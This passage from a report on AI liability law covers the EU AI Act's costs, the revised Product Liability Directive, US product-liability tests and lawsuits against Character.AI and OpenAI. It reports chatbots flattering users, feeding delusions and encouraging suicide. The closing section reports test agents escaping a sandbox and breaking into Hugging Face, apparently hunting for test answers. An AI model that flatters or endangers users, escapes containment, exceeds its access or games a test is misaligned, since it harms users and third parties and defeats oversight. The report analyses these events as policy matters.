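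In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the cost much higher, at €31 billion over five years for the European economy. It relied on the same study's estimate that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. Economists who had worked on the study objected that the 17% applied only to companies with no safeguards in place, and only to high-risk systems, perhaps 5% to 15% of the total. The official figure is more plausible for an ordinary system but too low for a small company starting with no safeguards.

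All these estimates predate ChatGPT and the duties on general-purpose models. The compliance costs in them are largely for staff time spent on testing, documentation and oversight. None includes the cost of retraining a frontier model, because nobody expected a typical provider to do that.

The official figures still suggest an upper limit on what the high-risk duties could be worth to a frontier developer. If 10,000 high-risk systems ran on its model, and each system's provider paid the full €14,500 for a model so good that no other compliance work was needed, the developer would earn a one-time €145 million. The real sum would be far smaller, because providers would need documentation and logs even with a perfect model. Providers might pay more to avoid fines, but only if a better model reduced that risk more than careful paperwork did.

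Postponement weakens the incentive further. A company that spent €1 million to be ready for August 2026 spent it 16 months too soon, which cost it about €135,000 at a 10% cost of capital. Some of its work may also not match the final standards. A rival that waited avoided that cost and that risk. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, advises companies not to delay because of the new deadlines, since the duties are unchanged and take a long time to prepare for. This is sensible advice for a company that believes the new date, but the accuracy and robustness standard is still a draft, so the main reason for the first postponement could easily justify a second.

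Unlike the American regulators who postponed the exhaust limits, the EU set no interim requirements for high-risk systems. Delay also affects research more than documentation. A company can write its documentation in the last few months before a deadline, but research on training a model to stop safely or give faithful reasons may take years and has to start while the deadline is still in doubt.

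## What product liability law makes AI developers answer for

The AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027, but another EU law will soon make AI companies pay for some of the harm their products do. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its basic rule of strict liability for defective products.

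### When software counts as a product

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, but the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes it in the new definition. According to its recitals (the explanatory notes that open an EU law), software counts whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. A chatbot is clearly software, but its developer might still argue that a wrong answer about a medicine is only information, and courts will have to decide.

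A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window saying that the AI can make mistakes won't protect the developer. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

A rented frontier model would probably count as a component of any product another company builds with it. Suppose a start-up's medical tool injures a patient because the model recommended a dangerous dose. The patient can claim the full amount from either the start-up or the model's developer, and no contract can take that right away. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the start-up's design or instructions. Otherwise, if the start-up goes bankrupt, the patient can seek compensation from the developer,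 as Vitek's patients did from DuPont.

The directive doesn't apply directly, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by 9 December, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve with no published draft. Germany passed its law on 8 October, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). At least four states have therefore finished, and the Netherlands and Slovakia were close to finishing in August. If a state misses the deadline, injured people will generally have to sue under the old national rules.

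### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used for work. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage.

The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, although other laws may. If the bank's loan tool wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant therefore has no claim under the directive against the tool's maker or the frontier developer. The bank also has no claim under the directive if the tool approves bad loans.

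The same gap exists for AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan makes the customer bear an AI agent's losses. The directive gives developers a stronger reason to prevent a chatbot from worsening a user's mental illness than to make a model reliable enough for a bank.

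### Updates and undiscovered defects

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably appeared after the product went on the market. The directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Developers control a model for as long as they can update it, which for a model that runs in the cloud means until they withdraw it.

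Suppose researchers discover in March that a chatbot sometimes persuades people with psychosis to stop taking their medication. A user is harmed in June, and the developer does nothing until September. The developer can't defend itself by saying the problem emerged after launch. This gives it a reason to watch for problems and fix them quickly, though a new filter would do as well as a retrained model if it prevented the same injuries.

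A developer may still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Because the defence depends on what science could have revealed, a developer gains nothing by failing to test. The defence also doesn't cover a well-known defect that nobody can fix. A developer that sells a model with a known dangerous behaviour therefore keeps paying for the injuries until it finds a remedy, which supports Weil's argument that strict liability encourages safety research. However, a court might decide that the public isn't entitled to expect a model without that behaviour.

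Member states can drop this defence. Finland's draft drops it, while Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and several others keep it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026).

### When good records save money

Injured people normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. That is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's computers. The directive therefore lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has shown that the claim is plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.

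The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. One example in the recitals is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence.

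A simple model shows why this could make logs valuable. Suppose n people claim damages of D each, and the product was really at fault in a share g of the cases. With complete logs, the court decides every case correctly and the company pays ngD. Without logs, the court can't tell the cases apart and sides with the claimant with probability w, so the company expects to pay nwD. Logs save it money when

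w > g

A company might face 100 claims of €200,000 each, with its product at fault in 40. Under a strict burden of proof, claimants without logs might win only 20% of the time, so the company would pay €4 million. If it kept logs that showed which claims were valid, it would pay €8 million, so it has a financial reason not to keep them. If the presumptions raise the success rate of claimants without logs to 70%, the company would pay €14 million without logs, and keeping them would save it €6 million.

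A company whose product was at fault in 80 of the cases would still prefer to have no logs. The AI Act removes much of that choice for high-risk systems, because under the recitals courts should presume a product defective if it lacks legally required logging. From December 2027, a company with a missing log could lose a lawsuit as well as be fined. A missing log is much easier to prove than a model's failure to meet the AI Act's standard of "appropriate" robustness, so this presumption gives companies more reason to add logging than to improve training.

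National laws will affect how valuable well-organised records are. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has. Finland's draft only lets courts decide how existing evidence is presented, and rules out fines for disobedience. German businesses expect extra paperwork, and their chambers of commerce asked for trade secrets to be protected and opposed extensive documentation duties in a position paper (DIHK, 2026).

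### When records help the other side

A company can use logs of what its product did to clear itself, but its internal tests are more likely to become evidence against it. The EU's disclosure rule covers evidence that a company already has. A court can require the company to organise that evidence, but the directive doesn't mention ordering new tests. A developer that never measured how often its model encourages delusions has no results to disclose. Reed Smith warns that many member states don't protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers, so those may have to be disclosed too.

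The risk is greater in the United States, where each side can demand far more of the other's documents before trial. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that people suing OpenAI will ask for internal safety evaluations, records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and messages about product plans. It also says that thorough, documented testing will help a developer's defence. Testing can therefore help or hurt the same company, depending on whether it fixed the problems it found or released the model anyway.

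Courts can also make a company keep logs it would rather delete. In 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A developer that stores every conversation has to expect such requests, and its users may object to the storage.

### How American courts judge a design

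American product liability is mostly state law, so the rules vary by state. Most claims against AI developers allege a design defect (a flaw in the design of the whole product line rather than a fault in one unit) or a failure to warn.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. According to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, rely on this test. California limits the test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience. Most people would have an opinion on whether a chatbot should discuss suicide methods with a teenager, but few could say how often a model should misread an X-ray.

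The risk-benefit test compares the design with a safer one. In simplified form, a company should have used the alternative if

C + U < H₀ − H₁

where C is the extra cost, U is the value of any lost usefulness, and H₀ and H₁ are the expected harm under the existing design and the alternative. Many states require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. Florida does not. In California, once the person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

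The risk-benefit test favours filters over training changes. In the earlier cost example, if the whole $200 million loss is harm to users, the filter prevents $120 million of it for $20 million, and the training change prevents $160 million for $150 million. An injured person's lawyer would therefore rather argue that the developer should have installed the filter. Once the filter is installed, the training change would still cost $150 million but prevent only another $60 million of harm, so the product passes the test without it. The developer then has no design-defect liability under this test for the remaining harm, though it might still have to pay under the EU directive.

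In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the company should have told users about a foreseeable risk, and that a warning would have made a difference. American courts generally expect a company to remove a danger when it reasonably can, even if it has warned people. But a developer that loses only a failure-to-warn claim has little reason to retrain its model, because the obvious response is to add an on-screen warning.

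### What would be an alternative to a trained model?

An engineer can point to a car's badly placed fuel tank and show where it should go. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI models don't fit this analysis, because nobody programmed any particular output. It cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

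Being unable to explain why a model wrote a sentence is a smaller obstacle for an injured person than it seems, because they only have to show that a product built differently would have been safer. If the product is a whole chatbot app, a filter or an age check is part of its design, so adding one should count as an alternative design. If the product is a model that other companies rent or download, the developer may argue that those companies are responsible for filters, and then the way the model was trained matters more.

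A different training method should also count as an alternative design, but it's harder to prove. The injured person's experts could compare the model with a rival's, or with another version from the same developer, if they can get access. They would also have to show that the alternative would have prevented this injury, which is difficult because models don't give the same answer every time.

Suppose the experts replay the conversation that preceded an injury 1,000 times. The original model gives a dangerous reply in 30 of the runs, and a differently trained model in 6. If q₀ and q₁ are the two failure rates, a rough estimate of the chance that the alternative would have prevented the injury is

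1 − q₁/q₀

or 80% here. This assumes that the alternative fails only in cases where the original would have failed too. American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so 80% is enough. If the new training had only reduced the dangerous replies from 30 to 18, the figure would be 40%, and the claim could fail even though the change would prevent two injuries in five. Courts face the same difficulty when a chemical raises the risk of a disease that people also get without it. A filter that reliably catches the dangerous reply avoids the problem.

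Retraining a model after an injury can also create evidence that the old version was defective. American federal courts generally don't allow later improvements as proof of a defect, but California's courts do in strict liability cases. Under the EU directive, a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective, so a developer has less reason to hesitate to improve its model.

### Product, service or speech

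American strict liability applies to products, but courts have traditionally treated software as a service. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of the claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a boy who had used the company's chatbot app. The court treated the app as a product because the claims concerned design features, such as the lack of an age check, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. It also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. If other courts agree, a frontier developer could be liable for an app it doesn't sell.

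The ruling decided only that the claims could proceed if the allegations were true. The court refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Courts have differed on whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, a California state court ruled in *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal court hearing claims about teenage addiction to social media considered whether each feature of the platforms resembled a product. In February 2026, a California court combined twelve suits against OpenAI under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The court didn't decide in that order whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its filings.

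Examining one feature at a time helps injured people get past the service defence, but it also encourages them to sue over specific flaws that are easy to describe in a complaint, such as a missing age check. A model's general tendency to agree with its user is harder to separate from what the model says, although the OpenAI suits allege a "sycophantic design".

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The court let the company raise its users' rights, but it wasn't prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage.

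AI companies may also rely on Section 230, the American law that protects online services from most claims over content that other people provide. A chatbot's developer would have to argue that its model only passes on what others wrote, which is hard to accept when the model composes each reply. A developer that also defends the chatbot's words as its own speech weakens its claim to immunity under Section 230. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression.

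If either defence succeeds, developers will be more exposed to claims about age checks, alerts and parental controls than to claims about what their models say. Liability would then mainly affect these product-level controls.

### Laws that politicians are still debating

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people bring claims under national laws that require fault, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Because those national laws can cover discrimination and financial loss, the refused loan applicant would have gained more from the withdrawn directive than from the one about to apply.

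Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split in October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Socialist members of the European Parliament called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, replied for the centre-right that the Act is already a full rulebook.

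In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes lawmakers' concern that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it doesn't compensate companies or make developers liable for products they haven't put on the market or into service. The AI Act can lead to fines and orders after such an incident, but it doesn't compensate the victim.

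US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

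Two Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' incentives in different ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits over how professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish technical documentation. The RISE Act would reward auditability directly, but a developer could earn the protection by describing a model's weaknesses without fixing them.

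### Who chooses the remedy?

A damages award makes a developer pay for an injury but lets it decide how to prevent the next one. That flexibility is useful when the technology changes quickly. Officials estimated the AI Act's costs in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so they could hardly have written a rule against chatbots that flatter people into delusions. A liability rule covers new dangers without an amendment. The developer also knows better than a judge whether a filter or a training change would prevent more harm for the money.

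The argument against flexibility is that developers also have to persuade judges and juries, who can see some remedies more easily than others. A company can show a jury a parental control and the date it launched. A training change that reduces dangerous replies from 3% to 2% is hard to demonstrate, and the remaining 2% will still lead to injuries and lawsuits. A company that wants to look responsible before a trial will probably choose the parental control, even if the training change would prevent more injuries.

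This objection carries more weight in the United States than in the EU. American risk-benefit claims, negligence claims and punitive damages all depend on whether the company behaved reasonably, so a visible safeguard helps the company in court as well as preventing injuries. Under the EU directive, a safeguard reduces what the company owes mainly by preventing injuries or supplying evidence. But the directive covers fewer kinds of loss, and it hasn't yet been tested in court.

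A cheap, visible fix is adequate if it prevents the injury, but such a fix may not be enough in the suits over sycophancy. A filter that checks one message at a time will probably miss a conversation that strengthens someone's delusion over several weeks, because no single reply looks dangerous. If those claims succeed, developers may find that the cheapest effective remedy is to change how the model responds in general.

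## Lawsuits against AI developers and the changes that followed

In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, just over five weeks after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company. Of the lawsuits so far, this one is the most likely to have changed how a developer trains a frontier model. But OpenAI had begun some of the work before the suit, and journalists, doctors and regulators were also pressing it to act.

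### Character.AI, from first suit to bankruptcy

Megan Garcia brought an earlier suit of this kind in October 2024 against a smaller company, Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. She sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that the app had drawn him into a dependent, sexualised relationship with a chatbot. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case.

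Character.AI announced changes at about the time Garcia sued. It added a pop-up with a crisis line, introduced a notice after an hour of use, and adjusted its models to show minors less sexual content. In December 2024, days after two families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers, which it said it had been developing for a month.

In November 2025 the company went much further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then it faced more lawsuits, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the American consumer protection agency), a new California law on companion chatbots and a Senate bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions.

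Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running, but the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, since Google had hired the company's founders in 2024 and chatbots are expensive to run. But the company sold little besides chatbot conversations, so claims that these were dangerous threatened its whole business. OpenAI, by contrast, can restrict what teenagers see and still sell its models to banks.

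Bankruptcy also limits what other families can recover. It normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and injured people and its other creditors then share what is left. A company in this position can't easily pay for years of research on safer training, but it can bar minors within weeks. DuPont made a similar choice when it stopped selling to implant makers, although it could have afforded the research.

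### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him act on them. OpenAI answered in November that the chatbot had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

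A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous answer later. OpenAI described this failure in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued, writing that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion to combine the California cases. Of the eight cases the motion discusses, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight involve minors, and parental controls and age checks would not have helped the adults in the other six.

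The group grew from 12 suits in February to 33 by December 2026, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and none of the suits appears to have reached trial.

The rulings in other cases have been about procedure or urgent relief:

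- The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause the case because of a parallel suit in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.
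- The same month, a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to the lawyers of the woman suing it, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, a day before the suit. Her lawyer said it had refused to act for months.
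- OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

So OpenAI has made all its changes so far without a court finding it liable for a user's death.

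### What OpenAI changed and when

The table sets OpenAI's main changes beside what was happening at the time. Events in the same row are not necessarily cause and effect.

| Date | Events around that time | What OpenAI changed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Users mocked an update that flattered them | Withdrew the update and began adding flattery tests to its launch checks | Training and testing |
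| 4 August 2025 | Press reports of users' delusions | Added break reminders and announced work on detecting distress | Product-level control |
| September 2025 | The Raine suit, FTC orders and a Senate hearing | Launched parental controls and began sending sensitive messages to a more careful model | Product-level control |
| October 2025 | California passed its companion chatbot law | Retrained the default model on distress, suicide and emotional reliance, and expanded access to crisis lines | Training and product |
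| January 2026 | The Garcia settlement | Began predicting which users are under 18 | Product-level control |
| February 2026 | A court grouped twelve suits together | Retired the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | Model withdrawn from the product |
| May 2026 | More suits | Trained the model to notice risk that builds up over time, and gave it short safety notes from earlier chats | Training and product |
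| August 2026 | State attorneys general settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media | Launched a separate ChatGPT for teenagers | Mainly product |
| September 2026 | Florida had sued in June | Built new protections for under-18s into the training of GPT-6 Astra | Training |

OpenAI deployed the retrained model on 3 October, within a week of launching parental controls, although theory predicted that legal pressure would produce cheap controls first and retraining later. Retraining was quick because OpenAI changed only post-training, the stage in which a developer adjusts the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training. A change at this stage can cost far less than building a new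 model, so a lawsuit doesn't have to threaten an enormous loss to make it worthwhile.

The same account explains how training can produce flattery. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those rated highly. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

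Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, gives a harsher account, in which managers overrode a warning from the team responsible for the model's tone because users returned more often to the flattering version.

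Polinsky and Shavell's argument that market forces make products safer does not hold in this case. In OpenAI's test, customers preferred the more harmful model, and most of them probably never noticed the harm to a vulnerable minority. Liability therefore adds more to safety here than it would for a model whose mistakes users could see.

GPT-4o's retirement may be another example. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But company officials had also said in meetings that they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, before the Raines sued, but brought it back for paying users when they protested. In February, OpenAI initially left the model available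 to software developers, so the retirement protected ChatGPT users but not people using other companies' apps built on GPT-4o.

### How much the retraining helped

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the October retraining. Staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide and self-harm, and those in which a user seems too attached to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI then trained the model to follow these guides and measured the result in several ways.

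| | Undesired responses in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Score on hard test conversations, August to October | Undesired responses as clinicians rated them, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | Down 65% | 27% to 92% | Down 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Down 65% | 77% to 91% | Down 52% |
| Emotional reliance | Down 80% | 50% to 97% | Down 42% |

The model almost certainly improved, but by less than the test scores suggest. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Almost any other model would score better than those models on such tests. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good response and used a language model to grade the answers.

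The clinicians' ratings are the most independent of the three measures, and they show the smallest gains. OpenAI had earlier said that the August version of GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed another 65%, poor responses should have fallen about 74% from GPT-4o, but clinicians found a 39% drop. They were rating especially difficult conversations, which may explain part of the gap. They also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

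For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the 65% fall seen in live use to both the new model and additional safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much came from training. The problem also remains large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its about 800 million weekly users at the time, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mental health professionals interviewed by the *New York Times* thought that GPT-5 was safer but that OpenAI might be understating the risk, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

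In November 2025, six days after the seven new suits were filed, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model that lost some of the earlier gain. It scored slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than August's, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). In live trials, it also appeared to do worse on emotional reliance but slightly better on mental health, though neither result was statistically reliable. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that the next model, GPT-5.2, scored better than earlier versions on both topics and on self-harm.

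OpenAI announced the next large update in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. It doesn't give the starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

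One of the newer lawsuits concerns a death after most of these changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy said he was suicidal. If this is true, a model retrained to handle distress still failed in the kind of long, gradual conversation that OpenAI had described as a weakness eight months earlier. OpenAI announced its training on risk that builds gradually in May, before the family sued in October.

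### Whether the lawsuits caused the retraining

OpenAI's work on users' distress began before the Raine suit. Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. The company was already working with more than 90 physicians on how its models should respond. In September, it said it had begun building family features earlier in the year.

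Work that predates Raine could still be a response to litigation. Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a judge let most of her claims proceed. OpenAI's lawyers almost certainly knew about that ruling. Unlike the European firms that waited for the GDPR to apply, OpenAI may have acted on the legal risk before the Raines sued.

Regulators also had leverage over OpenAI. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked its plan to restructure its business, told the company that recent deaths had shaken their confidence in its safety. OpenAI published its retraining results on 27 October, and the attorneys general cleared the restructuring a day later. The timing may be a coincidence, but at that point they could probably have done OpenAI more damage than a single family's claim could.

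Other companies made similar changes without facing a suit over a user's suicide. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. Many families had already sued Meta over its social networks, so it was under some legal pressure.

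Anthropic is a better comparison, because it sells mainly to businesses and doesn't allow under-18s to use its chatbot, Claude. In December 2025 it published *Protecting the well-being of our users*, which describes training Claude to handle conversations about suicide and to flatter users less. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, its newest model responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for a model released that August. Anthropic made a gain of this size in the same months as OpenAI, without facing a suit like the Raines'. This suggests that press coverage, professional pride or fear of future suits can be enough to prompt such improvements.

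The lawsuits probably made OpenAI move faster and do more than it otherwise would have. On 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and as many other improvements as possible within 120 days. The company released the parental controls on time. The suits also gave it a reason to keep making changes despite commercial pressure not to. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's account of the *New York Times* investigation.

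The evidence that legal pressure led to changes is stronger for the teenage features. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates a user's age from signals such as the times of day they are active. The software turns on restrictions when a user seems to be under 18, and adults can restore full access by proving their age with a selfie. This annoys some paying adults and brings in little obvious revenue, so OpenAI would have had less reason to build it without pressure from lawsuits and lawmakers. But the software also lets the company relax its rules for adults, which may benefit the company.

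Those features later affected training as well. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The age check, which began as a control around the model, became an input that the model learned to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the model to apply stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

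### Attorneys general and the FTC

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. They also say the company designed its models to keep users engaged by flattering them and mimicking emotion, and collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

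These claims create a different incentive from the families' suits. A company accused of deceiving people about safety can make its product safer, but it can also say less about safety, for example by quickly replacing a confident statement to parents with a cautious one. The complaints make it harder to rely on cautious wording because they challenge the design of the models as well as the advertising, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI now has to defend similar claims in nine state courts, including Florida's, and those courts may disagree on what it should change.

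The FTC is also investigating AI developers. As part of a September 2025 inquiry, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children from harm by companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

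The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is a rare case of a frontier developer linking a regulator's inquiry to model design, though a company under investigation has a reason to stress the burden.

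The FTC often settles such cases with a 20-year order that, in privacy and security cases, requires regular outside assessments. Such an order would create direct demand for logs and auditability. It would have less effect on how developers train their models unless the assessors tested the models' behavior.

### California's suit over escaped agents

The suits over chatbots concern what a model says to its user, but on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what its models did to another company. In July, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, when the agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were looking for answers to the test.

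According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

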